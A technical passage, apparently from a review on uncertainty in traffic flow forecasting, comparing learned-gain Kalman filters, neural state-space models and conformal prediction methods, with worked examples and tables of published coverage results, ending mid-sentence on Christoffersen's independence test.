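The filter's forecast and S are also the mean and variance in the Gaussian likelihood, so training on that likelihood determines the size of Q and R as well as their ratio. The intervals still assume normal noise, and they can be too narrow if the network overfits. They may also miss sudden changes. In DeepState, as *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (2020) describes it, the network computes the parameters from covariates (known inputs such as the calendar) and the observations only update the state, so a crash doesn't widen the intervals.

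Keeping the variance recursion helps only if the forecast uses the result. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Deep State Space Models with Attention Mechanism* (Ma, Yang and Pun, 2025) forecasts the load on mobile phone networks, not vehicle traffic. Neural layers supply F, Q and R, and the filter computes P at every step. But only the state estimate passes to the output layers, and the paper evaluates prediction accuracy. The filter's "observation" is also the output of a neural layer, so P is on an internal scale rather than in units of traffic.

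### A network that supplies the gain

*KalmanNet* (2021) replaces only the formula for the gain, K, with a recurrent network that computes it from recent innovations, corrections and changes in the observations. The filter still forecasts the state and the observation from a model, which may be inaccurate, and still corrects the state by K times the innovation. According to *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), training compares the corrected state with the true state and never supervises the gain itself.

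Having a network supply the gain K is attractive because it removes the need to know Q and R. But the update uses P only to compute K, so P is no longer needed once the network supplies K. Some versions contain recurrent units meant to correspond to Q, P and S. Training on the state error does not force these units to hold variances of the right size, since doubling both P and S leaves the gain unchanged.

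For traffic flow, nobody can observe the underlying level, so there is also no true state to train on. The obvious substitute is to train on the error in forecasting the next count.

Later versions change how the network computes the gain. *Split-KalmanNet* (2022) uses separate networks for different parts of the gain formula, because learning the gain as a whole can work poorly when one of Q and R is much further off than the other. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also learns the forecasting step, so it needs neither F nor the noise variances.

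### Recovering the variance from the gain

In one dimension, with H = 1, the optimal gain is K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R). Solving for P⁻ gives

P⁻ = K R/(1 − K).

A gain of K = 0.3465 and R = 4,900 give P⁻ ≈ 2,598, as in the local-level example. Adding R gives S = R/(1 − K) ≈ 7,498, so the interval is the same ±170.

Klein, Revach and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models*, proved the general version. Their proof requires a known R and at least as many independent measurements as state components. A model of one detector with a level and a trend does not meet the second condition. But a one-step interval for the flow needs only H P⁻ Hᵀ, which they derive before using that condition. Intervals for forecasts further ahead need the rest of P.

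The formula also assumes that the gain is optimal. Dahan, Revach and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian KalmanNet* that this is not guaranteed for a learned gain. The table shows what happens in the local-level example if the network learns a constant gain other than the optimal one.

| Learned gain | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Correct 95% interval | Interval recovered from the gain | Coverage of the recovered interval |
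|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 89 | ±175 | ±153 | 91% |
| 0.35 | 87 | ±170 | ±170 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 88 | ±172 | ±194 | 97% |
| 0.70 | 92 | ±181 | ±250 | 99% |

Gains from 0.2 to 0.5 produce almost equally accurate forecasts, so training on forecast errors can easily settle on any gain in that range. The recovered interval is much more sensitive to the gain than the forecasts are.

A wrong R can do more harm. At night, with a flow of about 300 vehicles per hour, Poisson arrivals give R ≈ 1,225. If Q is still 900, the optimal gain rises to 0.57 and the correct interval narrows to ±104. A program that still uses R = 4,900 would calculate ±208 from that gain, so its interval would widen as traffic became steadier. Setting R from the expected flow would avoid this.

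The method has an advantage when the noise is known but the dynamics are not, because the formula doesn't contain F. Klein and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional system with F = 0.9 and Q = R = 1, and gave both filters F = 0.5. The ordinary filter underestimated its error, while KalmanNet's error estimate was close to the actual error. According to the equations, the ordinary filter with the wrong F calculates an error variance of 0.53 for its corrected estimate, when the actual value is 0.89. The best constant gain under the same wrong F is about 0.72, so P⁺ = K R gives a variance of about 0.72, compared with an actual value of 0.71.

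A large disagreement between R/(1 − K) and the average squared innovation would show that the gain or R is wrong.

### A spread from repeated runs

Bayesian KalmanNet doesn't need R. It applies dropout inside the gain network and runs 20 randomly thinned copies, each of which produces its own gain and therefore its own state estimate. The average of these estimates is the final estimate, and their variance serves as P⁺. Dropout alone would represent only uncertainty about the network's weights, so Dahan and colleagues add a loss term that compares this variance with the actual squared error. Training adjusts the dropout rates as well as the weights.

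The added loss term could make the intervals too narrow. It is the absolute difference between the squared error and the predicted variance. As with absolute error in point forecasts, predicting the median minimizes this loss, and for normally distributed errors the median squared error is only 0.45 times the variance. If a network minimized this term perfectly, its 95% intervals would contain only about 81% of observations.

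The spread also depends on the latest innovation. As Dahan and colleagues write the algorithm, all the copies start each step from the same averaged estimate, so in one dimension they differ only because each multiplies the innovation by its own gain. If a flow matches its forecast exactly, all 20 copies give the same estimate and the stated variance is zero, although the level is as uncertain as before. In the local-level example, even if the spread had the right variance on average, its 95% intervals would cover the level only about 70% of the time.

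In Dahan and colleagues' simulations, the method's stated variances were usually close to its actual errors. When a pendulum's measurement noise variance was 100 times the assumed value, the method had the smallest error and the most credible variance of the four filters compared. In a linear system where the assumed process noise was wrong, recovering the variance from KalmanNet's gain worked better. Running the copies one after another took about 105 milliseconds, compared with 5 for KalmanNet, but the difference hardly matters when traffic counts arrive every few minutes.

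Results on real data are less favourable. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, tested filters on 11 indoor drone flights, holding out each flight in turn for testing and training on the other ten. Bayesian KalmanNet's 95% regions for position and velocity contained the reference values 53.9% of the time. The figure for a conventional filter with fixed noise variances was only 2.8%, but that filter assumed a measurement error of 0.1 metres per second while its typical velocity error was about 0.4, so an adaptive filter would have been a fairer comparison.

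Their own filter came closest to 95% coverage, at 91.2%. It keeps the variance recursion rather than training a network to do without it. One network multiplies the assumed Q and R by factors that change over time, and another makes a limited correction to the computed gain. Training rewards calibration as well as accuracy.

In a simulated radar test, one reading in ten contained a large error. On those readings, KalmanNet's position was off by 355 metres, the same as using the radar unfiltered, while the conventional filter was off by 115 metres and the new one by 93. KalmanNet was more accurate than both on clean readings because it had learned to follow the measurements closely. If a traffic detector falsely reported zero, its estimate would therefore be close to zero too.

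### A network as the model of traffic

If a network replaces F, the filter must compute how uncertainty about the current state affects uncertainty about the next one. The extended Kalman filter does this by treating the function as a straight line near the current estimate, which fails where the function bends. For example, motorway flow rises with traffic density up to capacity and then falls. Suppose capacity is 2,000 vehicles per hour, the estimated density is at the peak, and a density one standard deviation higher or lower would reduce the flow by 200. The slope at the peak is zero, so the linear approximation forecasts 2,000 and adds no variance for the uncertain density. If flow falls with the square of the deviation and the density error is normal, the correct mean is 1,800 and the standard deviation is 283.

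The unscented Kalman filter instead sends a few chosen points through the function and computes the mean and variance of the results. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Kuang and Lin, 2025) uses the network's structure to calculate the mean and variance layer by layer. If the nonlinear function in each layer is a sine, there are exact formulas for the mean and variance after one layer with normal input. For example, if X is normal with mean μ and variance ν, the mean of sin X is e^(−ν/2) sin μ. The method treats each layer's output as normal before passing it to the next, so the result is approximate for a deep network.

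They tested it on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection, with measurements far enough apart for the state to change greatly between them. The typical error was 9.8, compared with 12.5 for the best rival and 71 for the linear approximation, which did worse than ignoring the measurements. They report that the 95% regions contained the true state about 95% of the time. This is evidence for carrying uncertainty through a given network, but it doesn't cover the possibility that the network has learned the wrong dynamics, which Q would have to allow for.

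Sun, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network State-Space Estimators*, include this uncertainty by making the network's weights part of the filter's state. Each new observation then updates the weights and their covariance. This is manageable for their small tracking network, which has 30 weights, but a network with 100,000 weights would need a covariance matrix with ten billion entries.

A mean and a variance also can't represent a forecast that a road will either flow freely or jam. *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2021) uses neural networks to model both how the state changes and how it produces the observations, and simulates many possible futures to estimate uncertainty several steps ahead. These futures can split into two groups, even though the noise added at each step is normal.

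### Hybrids on real roads

*GKNet* (Sabbaqi, Taormina and Isufi, 2025) presents a hybrid for sensor networks, with test cases that include road detectors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The hybrid models process noise on the links between sensors and learns the size of the noise on each link. One version uses the standard Kalman equations and so retains a variance. Sabbaqi and colleagues found this version too slow and inflexible, and built a deep learning version inspired by KalmanNet.

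Gao, Isufi and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Net*, applied a learned gain to queues at traffic lights. This is a different task from forecasting flow, because the filter estimates the present length of a queue that loop detectors can't see directly. The state x is the queue length in metres:

x(t) = x(t−1) + u(t) + w(t).

The change u comes from counts of vehicles entering and leaving the road section every 10 seconds. Some vehicles leave by unmonitored exits, so Gao and colleagues estimate a constant rate for them by assuming there is no queue at 6:00 or 20:00. They then filter out slow drift and rapid noise.

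The observations are average speeds on short road segments, which vehicles with positioning devices report once a minute. The model assumes one speed inside the queue and another outside it. If a queue fills half of a 100-metre segment, and the speeds are 2 metres per second inside it and 12.5 outside, crossing the segment takes 25 + 4 = 29 seconds, so the expected average speed is 3.4 metres per second. The filter uses the difference between observed and expected speeds to correct its estimate of the queue length.

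The network learns only the gain for this correction, using 952 trainable parameters. It processes segments in overlapping groups of three, so the same network works on roads of different lengths. Training minimizes the error against queue lengths measured by radar.

The data cover 16 days on main roads in Rotterdam. On the main test section, the filter with the learned gain had a root mean square error of 86.77 metres and a mean absolute error of 58.14 metres. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method without a filter, had nearly the same errors, at 87.81 and 58.17 metres, and a lower percentage error. Replacing the learned gain with an extended Kalman filter raised the root mean square error to 217.58 metres. A version that used only data available at the time, as a traffic controller would have to, had an error of 100.58 metres.

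Gao and colleagues report neither an interval for the queue length nor its coverage. Recovering an interval from the gain would require R, which they treat as unknown and changing. A constant interval based on the overall error would be ±170 metres, but it would be unreliable because the errors differ too much over the day. For normal errors, the root mean square error is 1.25 times the mean absolute error. The ratio was 1.28 in the afternoon peak but 1.65 in the morning, so the morning errors were mostly small with a few very large ones.

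Radar measures the quantity being estimated, so a coverage test is possible here. *ON-Traffic* (2025), which estimates traffic density with a neural network and no Kalman filter, includes such a test on simulated traffic. Observed coverage matched expected coverage well, except that the intervals were too wide where the stated uncertainty was low.

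## Can intervals be corrected after training so that they cover the right share of flows?

If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain only 85% of the flows, its past errors show how much wider the intervals should have been. Conformal prediction uses errors on data that the forecaster hasn't trained on to set the widths. Its coverage is proven without assuming normal errors or a correct model, but the proof does assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Traffic flows don't satisfy this assumption because each flow depends on the ones just before it and on the time of day.

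### From held-out errors to an interval

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, has four steps:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the forecaster on the training set only.
2. Forecast every flow in the calibration set and compute a score for each, usually the absolute error.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this score q.
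4. Give every new forecast the interval ŷ ± q, where ŷ is the point forecast.

With 99 scores and a nominal level of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 142 vehicles per hour and the next forecast is 1,200, the interval runs from 1,058 to 1,342.

If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when sorted with the other 99, it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and then the interval contains the flow. This holds for any error distribution and any forecaster, though a poor forecaster will have a large q.

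The "+1" accounts for the new error. With 20 scores and a nominal level of 95%, the formula gives the 20th smallest score. The new error has 21 possible places among the scores, so coverage is 20/21, or 95.2%. Using the 19th score would give 19/21, or 90.5%. With fewer than 19 scores, even the largest is too small for a 95% interval, so the interval has to be infinite. A lemma in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) also shows that coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/n if no two scores are equal.

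The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future flows. A single set of 99 scores can easily give a q that is too small. If the errors are independent, the long-run coverage of a 90% interval built from 99 scores has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 6,800 scores, about 24 days of five-minute data, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 percentage points.

The proof also applies only to marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases, so it does not guarantee coverage at rush hour. In the earlier example, half the errors have a standard deviation of 30 (night) and half have one of 160 (peak). Split conformal prediction would give both an interval of about ±263, which contains practically all the night flows but only 90% of the peak flows. Overall coverage is then the stated 95%.

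### Why traffic breaks the assumption

The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint distribution. This is true of independent errors from one fixed distribution, but it isn't true of traffic errors, for three reasons.

One is serial dependence. In the crash example, several large errors came in a row, and shuffling would scatter them over the whole record. If the error distribution stays the same from month to month, long-run coverage can still be close to the nominal level, but the misses cluster. The calibration set also contains less information than its size suggests, because when one crash spoils twelve five-minute forecasts, the twelve errors are not independent.

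Drift is a bigger problem because when schools reopen or roadworks begin, the new errors no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. If normally distributed errors become 20% larger, a 95% interval based on the old errors covers only about 90% of flows.

The third reason is that detectors are linked. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series* that every detector's series can be exchangeable on its own when the network as a whole is not. Suppose the errors at detector A are independent over time, and detector B, five minutes downstream, repeats each of A's errors one time step later. Shuffling either series alone doesn't change its statistical properties, but shuffling the two together destroys the link between A's error and B's next one. An interval for B built from B's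 own past errors still has the right coverage, but it ignores A's latest error, which in this extreme case would predict B's next error exactly.

### Letting the width vary

Using a single q for all hours makes intervals too wide at night and too narrow at the peak. When flows are low, it also produces intervals that include impossible negative flows. *CONTINA* gives the example of a forecast of 7 with an error margin of 10, whose interval starts at −3. Changing the score solves much of this without affecting the proof.

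Conformalized quantile regression starts with a network trained with quantile loss to predict a lower bound L and an upper bound U. For each observed flow y in a held-out calibration set, the score is the larger of L − y and y − U, which is positive if y lies outside the bounds and negative if it lies inside. The method then subtracts q, a quantile of these scores chosen for the desired coverage, from every lower bound and adds it to every upper bound. If the network's intervals are too wide, q is negative and the adjustment narrows them. Wu and colleagues' QuanTraffic adjusts its intervals in much the same way.

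Suppose the network's bounds are 1,020 to 1,330 at 8:00 and 70 to 150 at 3:00, and q is 25. The corrected intervals are 995 to 1,355 and 45 to 175. The first interval grows by 16% and the second by 63%, because q is the same number of vehicles at any hour. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that this method typically gave tighter intervals than a closely related one.

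If the forecaster outputs a standard deviation σ, the score can be |y − ŷ|/σ instead. The interval is then ŷ ± qσ, and the correction is the same percentage at every hour. For normal errors and a correct σ, q for a 95% interval would be about 1.96. If q is 2.27 instead, every interval needs to be 16% wider, which adds 50 vehicles to the width at 8:00 but only 13 at 3:00. The last stage of DeepSTUQ also rescales all the widths by one factor, but it derives the factor from squared errors, so its coverage still depends on the errors being normal.

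### The same correction for a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter estimates the standard deviation of its forecast error as √S, so the score is |e|/√S, where e is the innovation. The interval is the forecast ± q√S, where q replaces the normal distribution's 1.96.

This corrects interval widths that are still wrong after tuning for point accuracy. In the local-level example, dividing both Q and R by ten left every forecast unchanged but narrowed the interval from ±170 to ±54. With these variances √S is 27.4, while the actual errors have a standard deviation of 86.6. The score that 95% of errors stay below, q, is therefore about 6.2, and multiplying √S by q restores the interval to ±170. Forecasts further ahead need a separate q for each horizon, because a wrong ratio of Q to R distorts the width differently at each.

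The closest published example comes from finance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, forecast squared daily stock returns with a GARCH model and divided each error by the model's predicted variance. With undivided errors, coverage moved much further from the nominal 90% in calm and turbulent periods. Dividing by S should help a traffic filter for the same reason if S follows the volatility. If S is constant, the division only changes the units.

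Conformal correction can give a filter and a neural network the same overall coverage, so they then differ in how wide their intervals are and when those intervals miss the observed flow. Setting data aside for calibration may hurt the network more, because it leaves less for training and a network has far more parameters to learn than a filter with two noise variances.

The correction can also hide a fault in the model. The local-level filter lagged 289 vehicles per hour behind a steadily rising morning flow. Suppose this happens for three hours a day and the filter works properly the rest of the time. An interval of about ±311 then covers 95% of flows overall, but only 60% of those within the three hours and nearly all of those outside them. Removing the daily pattern before filtering, as SARIMA does, would be a much better fix.

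### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès dealt with drift by adjusting the level during operation. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, uses a working level α_t in place of α when it picks a score from the calibration set, and updates it after every observation:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the flow and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. A hit raises α_t by γα, which slightly narrows the next interval, and a miss lowers it by γ(1−α), which widens the next interval. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, these steps are 0.0005 and 0.0095, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss. The working level α_t therefore avoids drifting up or down over time only if one interval in twenty misses.

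This balance leads to a bound on long-run coverage. Adding up T updates gives

α_(T+1) − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses).

The left-hand side can't become large. If α_t falls below zero, the method states an infinite interval, which can't miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the share of misses differs from α by at most

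(max{α_1, 1−α_1} + γ)/(γT).

With α_1 = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.96/(0.01T), or 96/T. 15-minute data has 96 observations a day, so the bound equals one divided by the number of days. Coverage is within 10 percentage points of 95% after ten days and within 0.3 percentage points after a year. The bound holds for any forecaster and any sequence of flows, exchangeable or not.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is still weaker than the one for exchangeable data, because it holds only on average over the whole stream. A 95% interval may miss an average of 4.8 of the 96 quarter-hours in a day. If all these misses fell within a two-hour rush, coverage there would be 40%, even though the long-run average would be exactly 95%. The update makes such clustering slightly more likely, because eight hours of night traffic without a miss raise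 α_t from 0.05 to 0.066, which narrows an interval based on normal errors by 6% just before the morning peak.

The method also reacts slowly to a crash. In the earlier example, the interval of ±170 would widen to ±177, ±187 and ±199 after the first three misses, whereas a GARCH variance widened it to ±547 after one. After six misses in a row, α_t is below zero, and the interval stays infinite for the next three and a half hours. *CONTINA* replaces infinity with twice the largest calibration score. Strictly speaking, this invalidates the proof, since such an interval can miss. A range from zero to a flow higher than the road can carry would be just as practical and would keep the proof valid.

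A larger γ reacts faster but makes the widths less stable. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, for which the bound is about twice as large. In their stock market test, coverage over any 500 trading days strayed from 90% no more than it would have if misses were random. They showed results for four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because a fixed level had clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Forecasting an hour ahead adds a difficulty because each result arrives four quarter-hours late, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed observations as an open problem.

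Adaptive conformal inference seems best suited to slow changes, such as gradual growth in traffic. It can be combined with scores divided by √S or a GARCH standard deviation, which respond within the hour.

### Equal coverage, different widths

Guo, Han and colleagues compared several conformal methods on four sets of five-minute traffic data. METR-LA contains speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles County. PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08 are three of the four sets of Californian freeway flows on which Qian and colleagues tested DeepSTUQ. Guo, Han and colleagues trained a graph neural network on the first 40% of each dataset, used the next 40% for calibration and tested on the last 20%. The network forecast one five-minute step ahead. Every method in the table worked from the same forecast errors, so any difference in the intervals comes from the correction.

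Two of the methods learn how large the next error is likely to be. *Relational Conformal Prediction for Correlated Time Series* (Cini, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) presents CoREL, which trains a second graph network on the calibration errors with quantile loss. The network learns which detectors' recent errors help to predict the next error at a given detector. It outputs quantiles of that error, which the forecaster adds to its point forecast.

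SCALE, developed by Guo, Han and colleagues, splits the errors at each moment into a smooth part that nearby detectors share and a local remainder. If three neighbouring detectors have errors of 50, 60 and 40, the shared part is roughly 50 and the remainders are 0, 10 and −10. The interval's width depends mainly on the shared part, the time of day and the day of the week, and is adjusted for the recent size of the remainders. They reason that congestion affects the shared part, which leaves remainders that are closer to exchangeable. As evidence, they report that the remainders are less correlated between detectors, but the remainders could still be larger at rush hour, which would also violate exchangeability.

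The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, with their average width in brackets. Widths are in vehicles per five minutes, except for the METR-LA speeds.

| Method | METR-LA | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 94.7% (13.6) | 95.3% (101) | 94.6% (96) | 94.9% (73) |
| Last 100 errors only | 91.0% (12.0) | 90.7% (86) | 92.0% (88) | 92.0% (66) |
| All errors, recent ones weighted more | 94.3% (13.3) | 94.4% (95) | 94.5% (95) | 94.6% (71) |
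| CoREL | 95.1% (12.2) | 95.4% (84) | 95.0% (86) | 95.0% (65) |
| SCALE | 94.4% (11.7) | 94.9% (83) | 94.8% (82) | 95.5% (61) |

Plain split conformal prediction gave coverage within half a percentage point of the 95% target on all four datasets, although traffic errors are not exchangeable. The conditions were favourable. On PEMS04, the calibration set covered about 24 days and the test set covered the next 12, which left little time for drift.

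CoREL and SCALE have similar coverage to split conformal prediction, but on PEMS04 their intervals were 17 to 18% narrower because their widths follow the traffic. Their interval scores were also better, at 108 for CoREL and 110 for SCALE, compared with 135 for split conformal prediction. In the example with night and peak errors, the constant interval of ±263 would have an average score of about 660, compared with 444 for intervals of the right width in each period. The narrower intervals may also have better coverage at the peak, but the published figures don't show whether they do, because every figure in the table is an average over all hours and detectors.

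Using only the last 100 errors gave the worst coverage on every dataset and, on PEMS04, the worst score of the five (142). Having so few errors should lower coverage by about one percentage point, not four. The daily cycle probably explains the rest, because 100 five-minute errors span eight hours and twenty minutes, so at 8:00 most of them date from the night. A conformal method with a short memory therefore has the same weakness as an adaptive Kalman filter whose memory is outdated.

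CoREL and SCALE produce narrower intervals, but their coverage guarantees are weaker. For CoREL, Cini and colleagues prove only that coverage is at least the nominal level minus the distance between the learned error distribution and the true one. If the two distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points in the probability of any event, a 95% interval is guaranteed at least 92% coverage, but in practice nobody knows this distance. The theorem for SCALE assumes a final step that sorts calibration scores, but the network as described uses its predicted quantiles directly. When Guo, Han and colleagues removed the smooth part of the errors from SCALE, its coverage on PEMS04 fell to 90%. A final split conformal step on further held-out data would be a sensible addition to either method.

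CoREL and SCALE performed about equally well. CoREL scored better on PEMS04 and SCALE on PEMS08 with all three forecasting networks. The choice of forecaster mattered about as much as the correction. On PEMS07, the average width of the plain split conformal interval was 101 with the least accurate network and 89 with the most accurate.

In Cini and colleagues' tests on METR-LA with 90% intervals, using other sensors' errors helped more when the forecaster treated each sensor separately than when it was a graph network. With the separate forecaster, CoREL, which uses those errors, scored 25.6 (lower is better), compared with 33.9 for a version that used only each sensor's own errors. With the graph network, the gap shrank to 26.9 against 30.1, because the forecasts already used data from neighbouring sensors. HopCPT, a rival that gives more weight to past errors from similar situations, did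 slightly better than CoREL there, but clearly worse in the comparison by Guo, Han and colleagues. Small differences between published methods may therefore depend as much on the set-up as on the methods.

### Coverage in every district

*CONTINA* covers a related task, forecasting the hourly number of taxi or shared-bike trips that start and end in each district of a city. Its method combines conformalized quantile regression with adaptive conformal inference and gives each district its own working level. New scores continually replace the oldest ones in the calibration set. Training used data from January to November, calibration used December, and testing used the following January to April.

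The New York taxi results for April show that a citywide average can hide variation. The intervals had a nominal level of 90%, and the figures are averages over four neural networks.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst district |
|---|---|---|
| QuanTraffic | 80.9% | 55.8% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| Split conformal | 89.8% | 71.9% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 90.0% | 88.9% |
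| *CONTINA* | 89.9% | 89.4% |

Split conformal prediction covered almost exactly the right share of outcomes on average, but in one district more than a quarter fell outside its intervals. A dispatcher using those intervals to send taxis there would have had too few or too many far more often than planned. QuanTraffic had outperformed its rivals in its designers' tests but did much worse in this one, four months after its last adjustment.

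Most of the improvement came from updating the level, since ordinary adaptive conformal inference already reached 88.9% coverage in the worst district. The main advantage of *CONTINA* is interval width. Its April intervals were 12% narrower than those of DtACI, a version of adaptive conformal inference that combines several step sizes.

*CONTINA* also sets a separate step size for each district by dividing 0.005 by the recent typical size of err_t − α. Daily coverage varied less between districts than with a fixed step. The stated reason for the rule is that traffic changes faster in some districts, such as those where a new railway station opens. But the formula gives a step of roughly 0.02 where 10% of intervals miss and only 0.01 where 30% do, so the level moves in smaller steps where the intervals miss more often. If the fixed step in the comparison was also 0.005, the benefit may come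 simply from larger steps.

### New sensors and changed conditions

A newly installed detector has no past errors from which to calculate an interval's width. *OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) instead gets the width by applying split conformal prediction to errors at the detectors used for training. Its forecaster takes a detector's coordinates and data from its nearest neighbours as inputs, so it can also forecast for a place where it has never trained.

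On freeway speeds from 228 sensors in Los Angeles, 90% intervals covered 91.5% of the observations at sensors left out of training. On 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, they covered 92.1%. But coverage at individual Los Angeles sensors ranged from 73% to 98%. Sorting the scores separately for sensors near a training sensor and sensors far from one widened the intervals for the group with lower coverage, raising its coverage from 80% to 86%.

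The "guaranteed coverage" in *OmniST*'s full title requires errors at new sensors to be exchangeable with errors at the old ones. Vashishtha proves that removing distant sensors leaves a sensor's score unchanged, but acknowledges that exchangeability has only empirical support. Exchangeability is plausible if the new locations resemble the old ones. But agencies tend to install detectors where traffic is already a problem, and errors there are likely to be larger.

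Vashishtha also tested whether coverage holds over time, though with daily air pollution in Delhi instead of traffic. Interval widths set for 90% coverage using the first half of the year gave 76% coverage in the second half and only 50% in the last third of the year. Adaptive conformal inference combined with a moving window of recent errors raised these figures to 89% and 96%, but made the average interval 78% wider.

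That method needs a steady supply of new observations. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested methods without that supply on seven engineering datasets, none of them about traffic. When the test data resembled the calibration data, the conformal methods' intervals covered at least 94.6% of outcomes at a nominal level of 95%. When the test data lay outside the range of the calibration data or came from a different operating regime, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always return an interval, and none of these was consistently better than the others.

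A twelfth method gave more weight to calibration errors from cases resembling the new ones, and produced no interval when there were too few similar cases. Coverage was close to 95% where it produced intervals, but it produced none for 85% of the cases. If a road gains a lane or a toll, an agency would have to collect counts under the new conditions before relying on any of these corrections.

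## How can one check whether intervals cover the flows they should?

Suppose that 88 of a day's 96 quarter-hourly flows fell inside their 95% intervals. Coverage is 91.7%, but this is weak evidence against the forecaster, because even a perfectly calibrated one would miss eight or more flows on about one day in nine. A longer record would show whether the overall coverage is right, but not whether the misses all came at rush hour or whether intervals at other levels can be trusted.

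### How far coverage strays by chance

If misses are independent, the standard error of coverage is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the nominal level and n is the number of forecasts. In about 95% of samples, a calibrated forecaster's coverage lies within 1.96 standard errors of p.

| 15-minute forecasts at one detector | n | Standard error (points) | Normal range for 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
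| One day | 96 | 2.2 | 90.6–99.4% |
| About three days | 300 | 1.3 | 92.5–97.5% |
| One week | 672 | 0.8 | 93.4–96.6% |
| 30 days | 2,880 | 0.4 | 94.2–95.8% |

Traffic misses tend to cluster, which makes these standard errors too small. For example, if intervals miss 40% of the time after a miss but only 3% of the time after a hit, they miss 5% of the time overall. The difference between the first two rates, ρ = 0.37, is the correlation between successive misses, and it multiplies the standard error by √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), or about 1.5. The standard error is then 3.3 points for one day of forecasts and 1.9 points for 300 forecasts.

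Adding detectors improves the estimate of coverage less than it would if misses at different detectors were independent. If the misses at any two of 100 detectors have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 detectors give about as much information as nine independent ones.

A block bootstrap allows for this dependence. It draws blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, until they make up a record as long as the original, then computes the intervals' coverage on that record. The standard deviation of that coverage over many repetitions estimates its standard error. Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) used two-day blocks and 2,000 repetitions in *Joint Upper-Bound Coverage and Route-Choice Utility*. They had 117,600 observations for Beijing but only 14 test days, and they caution that the resulting ranges do not guarantee anything about the city as a whole.

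*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) forecasts traffic in 293 areas of Beijing from taxi data. It flags a rival method's coverage of 89.8% as a failure because the target was 90%. A shortfall of 0.2 points is larger than chance would normally produce only if there are more than 86,000 independent forecasts, or about two and a half years of 15-minute data at one site. The 293 areas supply that many forecasts in three days, but the areas aren't independent, as the paper points out when it discusses anomaly detection. The paper's own method covered 91.4%, seven times as far from the target, but isn't flagged because only shortfalls count.

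Guo, Han and colleagues instead count any coverage within two percentage points of the nominal level as adequate. For 95% intervals, this allows 7% of flows to fall outside, which is 40% more misses than the nominal 5%. For 80% intervals, it allows only 10% more. A tolerance makes sense, because with a million forecasts even a trivial deviation is statistically significant, but it should depend on how many extra misses the user can accept. The bootstrap then shows whether the data are good enough to tell if coverage is within that tolerance.

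### Testing the number of misses and their order

Banks have a similar problem with "value at risk", a loss that should be exceeded on only 1% of days, for example. The usual test of the miss rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. With T₁ misses, T₀ hits and an observed miss rate of π = T₁/(T₀ + T₁), *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the statistic in a form equivalent to

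LR_uc = −2 log [ (1 − α)^T₀ α^T₁ / ((1 − π)^T₀ π^T₁) ].

A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the misses are at the stated miss rate α and at the observed miss rate. If the stated rate is right and misses are independent, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 24 misses in 300 forecasts, where 15 were expected, the statistic is 4.85, so the test rejects 95% coverage. It does not reject for any count from 9 to 22. If true coverage is 92%, the test rejects only about 60% of the time with 300 forecasts.

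Counting misses above and below the interval separately is also useful. If a 95% interval misses 15 of 300 flows, its miss rate is 5%, as intended. But if all 15 flows lie above the upper bound, the flow exceeds that bound 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. A green light timed for the upper bound would then be too short twice as often as planned.

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature checked only the overall rate and assumed a constant error variance even when this was clearly wrong. His test of independence counts four kinds of transition. For example, n₀₁ is the number of hits followed by a miss, and n₁₁ is the number of misses followed by another miss. In the notation of *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022), the statistic is

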